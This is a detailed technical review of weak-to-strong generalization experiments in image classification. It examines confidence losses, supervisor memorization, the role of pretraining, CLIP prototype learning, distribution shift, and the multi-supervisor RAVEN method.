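Burns and colleagues designed their confidence loss for yes-or-no questions in text. Guo and colleagues at Huawei and the University of Sydney applied it to images and replaced its fixed weight with one that changes from image to image. Students trained with the new loss score higher than those trained with the original in every comparison they report. But most of the students' gain over their supervisors comes from naive training. The supervisors also probably labeled images they had already trained on, which would make the gains look larger than they are.

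### The loss with a fixed weight

The confidence loss trains the student toward a mixture of the weak label and its own hard prediction, with the same weight *α* on the prediction for every example. This makes the student more confident in its existing predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor.

Training a student to be more confident could lead it to answer "yes" to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues counted a prediction as "yes" only if it was in the top half of its batch, because about half the answers in their datasets were correct. This made little difference in most settings but helped a lot in a few. They consider it practical only for tasks with few classes. The image version of the loss instead uses the student's most probable class.

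On text tasks, the loss worked largely as intended. Students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, and in a handful of the best cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their training labels. But the loss did slightly worse than naive training for small students, and it sometimes hurt performance when supervisor and student were close in size. It also depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to copy. When the researchers put the weak label in the prompt, the average PGR with this loss fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

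### A weight that depends on the image

With a fixed *α*, the student's prediction counts equally whether the student is 95% sure or 35% sure. Burns and colleagues briefly tried an alternative that gives the surer model more influence by multiplying the supervisor's and student's probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 1. If the supervisor gives "cat" 60% and "fox" 40%, while the student gives them 10% and 90%, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, and the new target is 86% "fox". The method beat naive training on two text tasks but did much worse than the fixed-weight loss.

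Guo and colleagues kept the mixed target and replaced *α* with a weight *β*(*x*) for each image *x*:

*β*(*x*) = exp(CE(student, own class)) / [exp(CE(student, own class)) + exp(CE(student, supervisor's class))]

Here CE is cross-entropy, "own class" is the student's top choice and "supervisor's class" is the supervisor's. For a single class, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives that class, so its exponential is 1 divided by that probability. Writing *p*(own) and *p*(weak) for the student's probabilities for the two classes, the formula simplifies to:

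*β*(*x*) = *p*(weak) / (*p*(weak) + *p*(own))

The student's own class is the one to which it assigns the highest probability, so *β* can never exceed 0.5. It equals 0.5 when the two models predict the same class, or when the student assigns equal probability to their two classes. If the student assigns 0.90 to its own class and 0.05 to the supervisor's, *β* is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. The student's prediction therefore counts for less when it disagrees with the supervisor more confidently.

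That is the reverse of what the paper describes. Guo and colleagues argue that a model whose soft label is close to its hard label is more likely to be right, and they want a confident student to be able to overrule a weak supervisor. Putting a minus sign before each cross-entropy inside the exponentials would produce the intended behavior. The weight would become *p*(own) / (*p*(weak) + *p*(own)), which is 0.95 in the same example and never falls below 0.5.

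Suppose that in this example the supervisor says "fox" with 60% probability and gives "cat" 10%, while the student says "cat". The different losses then train the student toward very different targets:

| Loss | Weight on the student's prediction | Target for "fox" | Target for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 0 | 60% | 10% |
| Adaptive, as printed | 0.05 | 57% | 15% |
| Fixed, *α* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 30% | 55% |
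| Fixed, *α* = 0.75 | 0.75 | 15% | 78% |
| Adaptive, with the signs reversed | 0.95 | 3% | 95% |

A misprint is plausible, since the paper has other errors. The few-shot gains it lists are about two points larger than its own scores imply, and its text and table give different years for the edition of a dataset the team used. In the paper's only analysis of *β*, Guo and colleagues found that *β* equaled 0.5 for a growing share of images as training went on, but both versions give 0.5 whenever the two models agree, so this finding doesn't show which version they used. The released code is therefore better evidence of which loss produced the results than the formula is.

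Good results would not settle it either, because the printed version could also help. Where the models agree, *β* is 0.5, so a label of 60% "cat" becomes a target of 80% "cat". This makes the labels that both models support more decisive, and those labels are probably more reliable than the rest. The printed version would then improve on naive training by emphasizing the better labels, without letting the student's predictions override the worse ones.

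Neither version uses the supervisor's confidence to set the weight, because only the supervisor's top class enters *β*. The adaptive loss also still needs tuning, because it replaces *α* with a temperature *T*, which flattens the probabilities before the calculation. At *T* = 4, the printed weight in the example rises from 5% to 33%. Guo and colleagues tried values of *T* from 0.1 to 8 and of *α* from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that accuracy varied less with *T*. This helps in practice because nobody has correct labels to tune with in a real weak-to-strong problem.

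### Gains on top of correct labels

According to the paper's abstract, the method outperforms training strong models on whole datasets. This claim rests on experiments in which the student learned from both the correct labels and the supervisor's predictions. These experiments test whether a weaker model's predictions help a student that already has the correct labels, which is a question about knowledge distillation rather than weak supervision.

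Adding a weaker model's predictions to the correct labels improves accuracy slightly. The largest student was ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet photographs by filling in hidden patches. It reached 83.53% accuracy when trained on correct labels alone. Adding predictions from a ResNet-50 that scores 80.36% raised this to 83.62% with ordinary distillation and 83.86% with the adaptive loss. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive loss raised accuracy by 0.55 to 2.06 points over correct labels alone across eleven pairs of networks.

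As with Noisy Student, a PGR would mean little here, because the students learned from more than the ceiling model did. The gains may not come from the supervisor's knowledge, since soft labels can help just by discouraging overconfidence, and the adaptive loss adds a form of self-training.

What the student copies from its supervisor also affects its accuracy. FitNet, an older method, trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's internal features as well as its predictions. With correct labels available, it lowered ViT-B's accuracy to 82.48%, about a percentage point below what the model reached without a supervisor. Guo and colleagues suggest that a weak model's features mislead a strong student more than its predictions do.

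Two further sets of experiments give weaker support. In few-shot learning, a model has to tell new classes apart from only a few examples of each. In two of these settings, the "weak" supervisor was slightly more accurate than the student's baseline (65.26% and 66.51%, against 65.08%), so they did not test weak-to-strong generalization. The team also used training sets with deliberately wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with the adaptive loss was the same as without a supervisor, while the fixed-weight loss lowered it by about a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive loss added 0.4 to 0.8 points.

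A weak teacher may be most useful early in training. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, from Princeton University, describes a method that uses a weaker teacher only until the student catches up with it. On ImageNet and CIFAR, students reached target accuracies in as little as about a fifth of the usual number of passes through the data. The method is meant to speed up training, and the student needs another source of labels once the teacher is no longer used.

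### Gains from weak labels alone

Guo and colleagues also trained students on the supervisor's soft labels with no correct labels, which is the weak-to-strong setting. They used ImageNet, five pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. The table gives accuracies, with the implied PGR in brackets. For CIFAR-100, it includes only the pairs with the largest and smallest gaps.

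| Dataset, supervisor → student | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Naive training | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 → ViT-B | 80.36% | 83.53% | 82.32% (62%) | 82.38% (64%) | 82.51% (68%) |
| iNaturalist, ResNet-101 → ViT-B | 67.42% | 75.28% | 71.57% (53%) | 71.73% (55%) | 71.99% (58%) |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-50 | 66.85% | 80.43% | 73.32% (48%) | 74.48% (56%) | 74.67% (58%) |
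| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40% | 77.20% | 76.45% (84%) | 76.37% (83%) | 76.66% (89%) |

On ImageNet, the student trained with the adaptive loss beat its supervisor by 2.15 points, but naive training alone gave a gain of 1.96 points. The adaptive loss added the other 0.19 points, equivalent to 95 of the 50,000 test photographs. On iNaturalist it added 0.42 points, and naive training again accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain. On CIFAR-100, averaged over the five pairs, the adaptive loss beat naive training by 0.74 points and the fixed-weight loss by 0.27 points.

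Differences this small could easily be noise in a single experiment, and the two ViT-B experiments have no measure of variation between runs. But the adaptive loss beat both alternatives in all seven weak-label comparisons, so it probably has a small advantage in this setup.

The ImageNet case is a fairly mild test of weak supervision because the ResNet-50 supervisor is only 3.17 points below the ceiling, whereas AlexNet was 18.3 points below the ceiling for ViT-B/8. On CIFAR-100, naive PGR tended to fall as the gap widened, from 84% for the smallest gap to 48% for the largest.

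The students also differed in their pretraining. Guo and colleagues present their work as a study of vision foundation models, by which they mean networks pretrained on ImageNet. ViT-B fits that description, but their CIFAR-100 students started from random weights. Those students still beat their supervisors by 4 to 8 points.

### Labeling the supervisor's own training images

Burns and colleagues had their supervisors label only data the supervisors had not trained on. Guo and colleagues describe no such split. They appear to follow the usual distillation recipe, in which the supervisor labels its own training images, so their supervisors may have passed on correct labels they had memorized.

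In the extreme case, a supervisor might score 67% on new images but have memorized every correct label in its training set. A student trained on the supervisor's top choices for the training images would then be learning from the correct labels, and it would reach the strong ceiling. Its PGR would be 100%, although it would never have learned from a wrong label.

Partial memorization has the same effect to a lesser degree. PGR measures the student's progress from the supervisor's score on new images, but the student learned from labels that were better than that score suggests.

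The supervisors clearly had not memorized everything, because their labels contained real errors or a good deal of uncertainty. The ResNet-50 student that learned from MobileNet-V2 alone finished 7.1 points below its ceiling, which would be hard to explain if nearly all its labels had been right and confident. Even with the correct labels added, ordinary distillation from MobileNet-V2 left that student 1.8 points below its ceiling.

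How much of the gain comes from memorization depends on each supervisor's accuracy on the images it labeled, which the paper does not report. The problem is probably worse where there are few images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and iNaturalist has about 54 per species, compared with nearly 1,300 per class in ImageNet. A small network may also memorize less than a large one, so the size of the effect could vary from pair to pair.

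This problem affects the comparison between losses less than it affects the PGRs, since naive training and both confidence losses used the same supervisors. But the ranking could change with the quality of the labels. A loss that favors the supervisor's labels has an advantage when most of them are right, but should do worse than one that lets the student overrule the supervisor when many are wrong.

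### The losses on images the supervisor had not seen

Jeon and colleagues included both losses in their ImageNet rerun with ViT-B/8, where retrained versions of AlexNet, about 55% accurate, labeled photographs that they had not trained on:

| Training method | Student's score | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 66.83% | 61% |
| Adaptive weight | 67.88% | 66% |
| Fixed weight | 68.26% | 68% |

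The adaptive loss again beat naive training, this time by just over a point, so its advantage doesn't depend on memorized labels. But of the two confidence losses, the fixed-weight one did better by 0.38 points, whereas Guo and colleagues found the adaptive one better.

This is roughly what we would expect from the printed formula. When the supervisor is wrong on 45% of images, a student can gain more by departing from its labels, and the printed adaptive loss gives the student little weight where the two disagree. Jeon and colleagues mark the methods they had to code themselves, and the adaptive loss is not among them, so they probably used the released version. However, they tuned the learning rate and training length for each method, and their student was a probe instead of a fully retrained network. Either could also explain a difference of 0.38 points.

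Neither confidence loss reliably improves on naive training outside this setting. When AlexNet labeled unfamiliar kinds of image, neither recovered more than 7% of the gap. Jeon and colleagues also tested both on Amazon reviews, with supervisors trained on the same kind of review, and both did worse than naive training. With Llama models, PGR was 31% for naive training and about 17% for each confidence loss. With Qwen models, it was 53% for naive training, 27% for the fixed weight and 23% for the adaptive one. The supervisors were less than two points below the ceiling, so the differences in accuracy were about half a point at most. Still, the results are in line with those of Burns and colleagues in text, where the confidence loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was large and could do harm when it was small.

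## What the student's pretraining contributes, and the case of CLIP

Confidence losses added little to the gains from naive training, so most of the students' improvement must come from something else. The obvious candidate is the features they learned in pretraining. Good features could make it hard for a student to copy the supervisor's errors. They could also let the student do the task before it sees any weak labels, in which case beating the supervisor would be little evidence that the labels helped.

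### How features filter out errors

Suppose a pretrained network places photographs of cats close together in feature space, well away from foxes, and the supervisor labels one in five cats as a fox. If the student is a linear classifier on these features, it separates classes with a flat boundary, so it has trouble singling out mislabeled cats that are scattered among the others. The boundary that best fits the labels runs between the cats and the foxes, and the student classifies every cat correctly. If the supervisor instead mislabels all the gray cats, and the network places gray cats together, a flat boundary can separate them from the other cats, and the student learns the mistake.

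So the supervisor's errors need to be scattered in the student's feature space, which is more likely if the supervisor relies on different features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's brand from either its logo or its body shape. A supervisor that learned body shapes from a limited number of noisy examples makes mistakes tied to body shape. A student that relies on logos can't predict these mistakes, so they average out.

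For linear regression, they calculated how much of this error survives. The formula below covers only the variance, meaning the part of the expected squared error that comes from noise in the supervisor's own training labels:

student's variance / supervisor's variance = [*d*ₒ + (*d*ₛ/*N*)(*d*𝓌 − *d*ₒ)] / *d*𝓌

Here *d*ₛ and *d*𝓌 are the numbers of independent feature directions that the student and supervisor use, *d*ₒ is the overlap between them, and *N* is the number of weak labels. Suppose the supervisor uses 200 directions, the student 100, and there are 1,000 weak labels. With an overlap of 10, the student's variance is (10 + 0.1 × 190)/200, or 14.5% of the supervisor's. With an overlap of 90, it is 50.5%. More labels would lower these figures, but never below 5% and 45% respectively, because the student inherits all the variance in the shared directions.

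Simulations with these dimensions matched the theory. They also included a baseline that PGR leaves out, the same student trained directly on the correct but noisy labels that the supervisor had learned from. With an overlap of 90, the weakly supervised student beat its supervisor but not this baseline. With an overlap of 10, it beat both until there were enough original labels for direct training to do better. This baseline matters in practice because anyone who has the labels to train a supervisor could train the student on them instead.

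The tests on real images are weaker evidence. Linear probes on five ResNets learned to estimate age from photographs of faces, and a probe on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, then learned from those estimates. PGR tended to be higher with the three larger ResNets than with the two smaller ones. The estimated overlap with CLIP was 58% of the ResNet's own dimensions for the larger three and about 86% for the smaller two.

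These estimates probably don't measure real overlap. Two networks have no common coordinates, so Dong and colleagues matched their features through a random matrix, which scrambles any alignment between them. The result should then depend only on the dimensions. CLIP has 443 directions and 768 features, and ResNet-50 has 522 directions, so two randomly oriented sets of features would give an overlap of 443 × 522 / 768 = 301.1. The published overlap is 301.06. The same calculation, dividing by the smaller of the two feature counts, reproduces all five published values to within 0.2%. The experiment therefore compared ResNets with 2,048 features to ResNets with 512, and it can't show whether different features help. A similar test with a DINOv2 student on colored handwritten digits appears to have the same problem.

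In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the overlap estimate, they added random noise to the training labels, and PGR rose for both the faces and the digits. This supports the narrower claim that students filter out errors caused by noise in the supervisor's training data.

### Better pretraining with the same supervisor

A more direct test gives the same weak labels to students with different pretraining. Jeon and colleagues used two small supervisors, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, with two self-supervised students, and averaged the PGR over their image tasks:

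| Supervisor | Training method | DINO ViT-S/8 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Naive | 20.2% | 27.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Fixed-weight confidence loss | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| SqueezeNet | Naive | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| SqueezeNet | Fixed-weight confidence loss | 17.7% | 22.3% |

DINOv2 extends DINO with more data and the added task of filling in hidden parts of an image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) calls it the first self-supervised method to produce general-purpose features competitive with CLIP's. The DINOv2 student's PGR was never lower than the DINO student's in these four comparisons, but in two of them it was practically the same. PGR understates the DINOv2 student's advantage if its ceiling was higher. However, the DINOv2 student was a much larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

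### Is pretraining necessary?

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the student's pretraining by keeping the network the same and varying how long it had been pretrained. The experiments covered only language models, and the students were 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Supervisors with about a billion parameters labeled which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, and the students learned from those labels.

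Students built on the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Students built on later checkpoints beat it, and their accuracy improved with further pretraining before leveling off. Student accuracy closely followed the accuracy of a linear probe for the relevant concept on the checkpoint's features. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy.

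Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is an "essential prerequisite" for weak-to-strong generalization, but their design makes this result almost inevitable. They trained only a linear layer on each frozen checkpoint, so the student couldn't improve an early checkpoint's nearly random features and would probably have done badly even with correct labels. The correlation is also less surprising than it sounds, because it compares two linear classifiers on the same features.

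Their mathematical argument treats pretraining as a way to start the student near the right answer. Training on weak labels then moves it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops the progress. In simulations, a student whose starting point had a correlation of 0.1 with the right answer never passed the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or above soon did, then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level as training continued. But the argument has a similar limit, because the proof assumes a task so hard that a student starting from random weights can't learn it even from correct labels. Pretraining is therefore necessary by assumption. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that gains can occur without pretraining in other settings, and say that their argument concerns language models.

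The general claim has counterexamples. The CIFAR-100 students of Guo and colleagues started from random weights and still beat their supervisors, although memorized labels may explain part of that gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner counterexample, using two-layer networks in which only the top layer learns and the bottom layer stays random. The supervisor has few units and learns from unlimited correct labels, so all its error comes from being too small. The student has many more units and learns only from the supervisor's outputs.

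The student can do much better than its supervisor even when neither network learns any features. In one set of simulations, supervisors had 16 to 256 units and the student had 16,384. The best student's loss was about 1.18 × (supervisor's loss)^1.85. By this formula, a supervisor loss of 0.5 gives a student loss of 0.33, and a supervisor loss of 0.1 gives a student loss of 0.017.

The gain depends on stopping early, because gradient descent fits broad patterns before fine detail. In these experiments the correct function was a broad pattern, while much of the supervisor's error was fine detail, so a student that stopped at the right moment had learned mostly the correct part. Students that trained to the end copied the supervisor and gained nothing. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that in such networks the student's loss can't shrink faster than roughly the square of the supervisor's,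 so a very poor supervisor can't produce an excellent student.

So pretraining is not always required. A network's built-in bias toward simple functions can be enough when the correct answer is simple. But random features are poor at distinguishing a thousand kinds of object, and Yao and colleagues' finding is more relevant to that task: if only the top layer learns, the features below it must already separate the classes. This probably also applies to the DINO students that learned from AlexNet, since they were linear probes on frozen networks, though the direct evidence comes from text.

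### CLIP already knows the class names

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021, gains a different kind of knowledge from pretraining. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP is pretrained on batches of images from the web with their captions. Training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Images and text therefore end up in a shared space, where a picture of a truck lies near the words "a photo of a truck".

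This lets CLIP classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes "a photo of a ..." for each class, embeds these phrases, and picks the class whose phrase has the embedding closest to the image's. Closeness means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

Unlike DINO, CLIP learned class names from its captions, which is the kind of pretraining leakage that Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid. To find out whether weak labels taught CLIP anything, researchers have to compare the trained student with CLIP before it was trained on those labels, as well as with its supervisor.

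### Class prototype learning

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles. They treated each style as a separate task, in which a vision-only network learned from correctly labeled images and then labeled other images in the same style for the student, CLIP.

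Li and colleagues first tried two standard ways of adapting CLIP. A linear probe uses only CLIP's image embeddings. Prompt tuning keeps the class names but replaces the words around them, such as "a photo of a", with trainable numbers. Both methods tended to overfit the weak labels and end up close to the supervisor's accuracy.

Their own method, class prototype learning, stores one embedding for each class, called its prototype:

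1. Set each prototype to CLIP's text embedding of "a photo of a ..." followed by the class name.
2. Measure the cosine similarity between each training image and every prototype, and convert the similarities into class probabilities.
3. Compare these probabilities with the supervisor's soft label, using a loss that grows as the two diverge.
4. Adjust the prototypes to reduce the loss. Both encoders stay fixed, and the text encoder is no longer needed after the first step.
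5. Assign each test image to the class with the most similar prototype.

The result is close to a linear probe, since it also scores each class with a weighted sum of CLIP's image features. The main difference is that a standard probe learns each class's position from the weak labels, while the prototypes start at positions given by CLIP's captions.

The table gives accuracies for students trained on soft labels. The ceiling is the accuracy of CLIP trained on correct labels, and the last column gives the PGR for prototypes.

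| Style | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Linear probe | Prompt tuning | Prototypes | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 67.2% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 69.6% | 73.1% | 84% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 50.8% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 46.1% | 75% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 72.2% | 68.3% | 68.4% | 71.8% | 90% |
| Quick drawings | 46.7% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 39% |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 85.3% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 85.4% | 129% |
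| Sketches | 52.3% | 66.6% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 64.0% | 82% |
| Average | 58.5% | 66.5% | 61.1% | 60.8% | 64.7% | 78% |

The 3.67% improvement in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point difference between the averages for prototypes and the linear probe, the best of eight baselines. Nearly half of that difference comes from infographics, where prototypes led by about 10 points. On quick drawings, prototypes were 0.19 points behind.

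The PGR of 129% for photographs means very little, because the gap was only 0.24 points. The ceiling was this low partly because the ceiling model had at most about 42,000 photographs, while the supervisor learned from about 121,000 correctly labeled ones. The scoring may also be flawed. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of DomainNet's test images for it, but their description of the final step refers to the whole test set, which would include images the students had trained on. This may just be a slip in notation.

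Among the baselines, linear probes averaged 57.7% with hard labels, slightly below the supervisor, and 61.1% with soft labels. This fits the suggestion that hard labels may have lowered the original ViT-B/8 score in the AlexNet experiment. The fixed-weight confidence loss was unreliable here because it trains the student to trust its own predictions, which does harm when they are often wrong. With a linear probe it reached only 18.4% on infographics, far below the supervisor's 31.7%, while the adaptive version reached 33.8%.

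Prototypes beat the other methods in further tests. With BLIP, another vision-language model, as the student, they averaged 64.1% on DomainNet, compared with 59.4% for the best baseline. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, they averaged 75.4% with CLIP, compared with 73.2%. These results make the ranking of methods fairly well supported. Besides accuracy, a student might need to learn adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs altered to cause mistakes. *Robust SuperAlignment* reports that standard weak-to-strong training typically fails to give vision-language models this robustness, and proposes a training method designed to transfer it.

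### Did the weak labels help?

Li and colleagues do not report CLIP's accuracy before training on the weak labels, although their algorithm produces it. Before the first update, the prototypes are the text embeddings of the class names, so the student is zero-shot CLIP with a single prompt. On clipart, the weak labels added about one point if that model scored 72%, but 18 points if it scored 55%. The supervisor's score and the PGR would be the same in both cases.

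Scores from other papers can't reliably fill the gap. *CLAP* (2023) reports zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet for one version of CLIP, but Li and colleagues do not name the version behind their main results. Scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) averages the embeddings of many phrases for each class, including "a clipart of a ...". In *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026), a prompt that mentions style helped a smaller CLIP model slightly but generally hurt two larger ones. A fair baseline would use the same version of CLIP as Li and colleagues, with reasonable prompts.

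An experiment with different supervisors shows why this baseline matters. Li and colleagues trained the student on clipart, using labels from five networks. All five shared a ceiling of 74.3%. The table shows three of them, including the least and the most accurate.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Linear probe | Prototypes | PGR for prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CvT-13 | 51.3% | 65.9% | 71.9% | 90% |
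| ResNet-18 | 55.2% | 66.8% | 72.3% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 69.5% | 71.5% | 72.5% | 63% |

Supervisor accuracy varied by 18 points, but the five students that used prototypes were all within 0.7 points of one another. (The paper labels these scores as BLIP's, though the ceiling is the same as CLIP's in the main experiment.) The student may be very good at filtering out errors, or it may have started near 72% and learned little from any supervisor. PGR can't distinguish between these explanations. It is highest for the worst supervisor, because a lower supervisor score raises PGR when the student's score barely changes. The linear probes, which had to learn the classes from the weak labels, depended much more on the supervisor.

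Quick drawings provide the best clue that weak labels can be useful to CLIP. Li and colleagues describe CLIP's zero-shot ability on these drawings as low, because they differ greatly from its pretraining images. The weak labels must therefore have taught the student much of what it ended up knowing. But with CLIP, prototypes also had their lowest PGR on quick drawings and no advantage over a linear probe. With BLIP, they led the probe there by 1.7 points, their smallest lead in any style.

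This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which describes the method as robust "particularly when pretraining is limited". No experiment in the paper varies the amount of pretraining, and the results on quick drawings suggest the opposite. CLIP had learned little about such images from its captions, so starting from its text embeddings helped little, and the student finished only 1.3 points above its supervisor. Much of the far larger gains on infographics and sketches may therefore come from what CLIP could already do. Measuring the prototypes' accuracy before the first update would show how much.

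## When the supervisor labels unfamiliar or biased images

A supervisor can struggle with images unlike those it learned from, as CLIP does with quick drawings. In most of the experiments so far, supervisors labeled familiar kinds of images, but real supervisors won't always do so. A radiologist who trained on one type of scanner, for example, may misread scans from another. Researchers call a difference between the data a supervisor learned from and the data it labels a distribution shift. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), a biology paper, points out that researchers rarely test weak-supervision methods under shifts that may change the supervision itself.

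In tests on images, Jeon and colleagues found that naive training usually recovers little or none of the gap when the supervisor is unfamiliar with the images.

### Damaged photographs

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage, such as blur, noise, fog or heavy JPEG compression. AlexNet, which had learned from undamaged photographs, labeled the damaged ones for a linear probe on DINO ResNet-50. The researchers then tested the student on other photographs with the same type of damage. These are some of the results with the original AlexNet:

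| Damage | AlexNet | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 40% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 10% |
| Fog | 13.9% | 47.3% | 2% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 40.1% | −1% |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9% |

Jeon and colleagues report that, averaged over two sets of experiments, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 types of damage. PGR was negative for 6 types with the original AlexNet and for 14 with versions whose final layer the team had retrained. For one of those 14 (fog), however, the student was slightly more accurate than its supervisor according to the printed figures.

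The losses on the 11 types were also small, with the student never more than two points below its supervisor, while the ceiling was 20 to 36 points above it. So the main failure is that the student no longer outperforms its supervisor, and the student's own ability goes almost entirely unused.

Damage also makes AlexNet less accurate, and lower accuracy alone could reduce PGR. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time and had each version label ordinary ImageNet photographs for a DINO student. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The ImageNet-C results fit this pattern, since PGR reached about 10% only for the four types of damage on which the original AlexNet was still at least 37% accurate. Those results therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of low accuracy.

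### Other cameras, hospitals and years

Jeon and colleagues also used three datasets in which the shift arises naturally. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the task is to identify the animal. Camelyon17 contains small patches of tissue slides, and the task is to detect tumors. FMoW contains satellite images, and the task is to classify what a building or piece of land is for. The supervisors, all AlexNets, learned from some camera locations, hospitals or years and then labeled images from others. The student was a linear probe on DINO ViT-B/8. The figures are averages over ten runs:

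| Dataset | What changed | Supervisor | Naive student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2.5% |
| FMoW | Year | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1.3% |

(The researchers calculated PGR within each run before averaging, so it differs slightly from what the average scores imply.)

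The half-point loss on FMoW is too small to count as real harm, because the supervisors' scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. But none of the three datasets showed a substantial gain. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same kind of student recovered 61% of the gap.

Although DINO was pretrained on ImageNet photographs, a probe on its features detected tumors with 97.9% accuracy when trained on correct labels from the new hospital. The student's features were therefore adequate for the task, but they didn't make up for the supervisor's mistakes.

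### Why a shift makes errors systematic

Most of the errors in the weak labels for Camelyon17 must have been systematic. The task has two classes, and about a third of the weak labels were wrong. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly and at random, a student with such good features should have averaged them out and scored close to 97.9%, but it scored 67.8%.

A supervisor's mistakes on familiar images tend to fall on odd or borderline cases that have little in common. A distribution shift changes many images in the same way, so it can lead the supervisor to give them all the same wrong label.

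Suppose a supervisor learned to detect tumors on pale slides and is then used at a hospital that stains its slides darker. It treats the dark color as a sign of a tumor, so it still labels 94% of tumor patches correctly but calls 60% of healthy patches "tumor". With equal numbers of tumor and healthy patches, 67% of its labels are correct.

If the student can learn exactly which shade triggers the supervisor's mistake, it copies the mistake and also scores 67%. If it can only tell healthy tissue from tumors, it learns the most common label for each, which is "tumor" both times, and scores 50%. A student can do worse than its supervisor in this way because the supervisor mislabels most healthy patches, so averaging their labels removes the correct ones instead of the errors.

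Lang and colleagues' explanation is that correctly labeled neighbors keep a student from copying a wrong label. A shift in the images also undermines this explanation, because a mislabeled image may have few such neighbors if a new stain or fog affects every image.

Jeon and colleagues did not analyze which images their supervisors mislabeled, so this explanation is an inference. The Camelyon17 scores are good evidence that the errors were systematic, but they don't show why the errors occurred.

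### RAVEN: learning which supervisor to follow

The shift also made the supervisors differ more in accuracy. Jeon and colleagues trained several AlexNets on the same data with different random seeds. Their accuracies stayed within about two points of one another on familiar images, but on unfamiliar images the standard deviation was 5.2 points for Camelyon17 and 6.6 for iWildCam. Relying on the better supervisors should therefore help, but there is no way to know which ones are better without correct labels.

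The team's method, RAVEN, lets the student work this out during training:

1. Train several supervisors, three in the main experiments, and have each give every new image a soft label.
2. Find the images on which all the supervisors choose the same class. Train the student on these first, using the plain average of the soft labels. This warm-up takes between 10% and 50% of the training.
3. Switch to all the images, and use a weighted average of the soft labels as the target. The weights add up to 1 and start out equal.
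4. After each batch, adjust the student to fit the target better, and adjust the weights so that the target fits the student better.

The last step works because the loss is a weighted sum:

loss = *θ*₁*C*₁ + *θ*₂*C*₂ + *θ*₃*C*₃

Here *θ*ᵢ is the weight on supervisor *i*, and *C*ᵢ is the cross-entropy between that supervisor's labels and the student's predictions. Moving weight to the supervisor with the lowest *C* reduces the loss, so the student increasingly trains on the labels that already best match its predictions. Without the warm-up, this could simply favor the supervisor whose labels happen to match an untrained student's predictions.

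The table compares RAVEN with two other ways of using three supervisors. One weights them equally, and the other follows only the best of the three, which the researchers identified using correct labels.

| Dataset | Naive, one supervisor | Equal weights | RAVEN | Best supervisor only | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.2% | 97.9% |
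| FMoW | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 28.6% | 59.7% |
| Average PGR | 1.8% | 10.4% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 100% |

The paper describes RAVEN's advantage over equal weights as a 55% improvement, which is the relative increase in PGR from 10.4% to 16.1%. The gain in accuracy is a little over two points. RAVEN still leaves about 84% of the performance gap unrecovered, and using five to seven supervisors raises the average PGR to only 19.3%.

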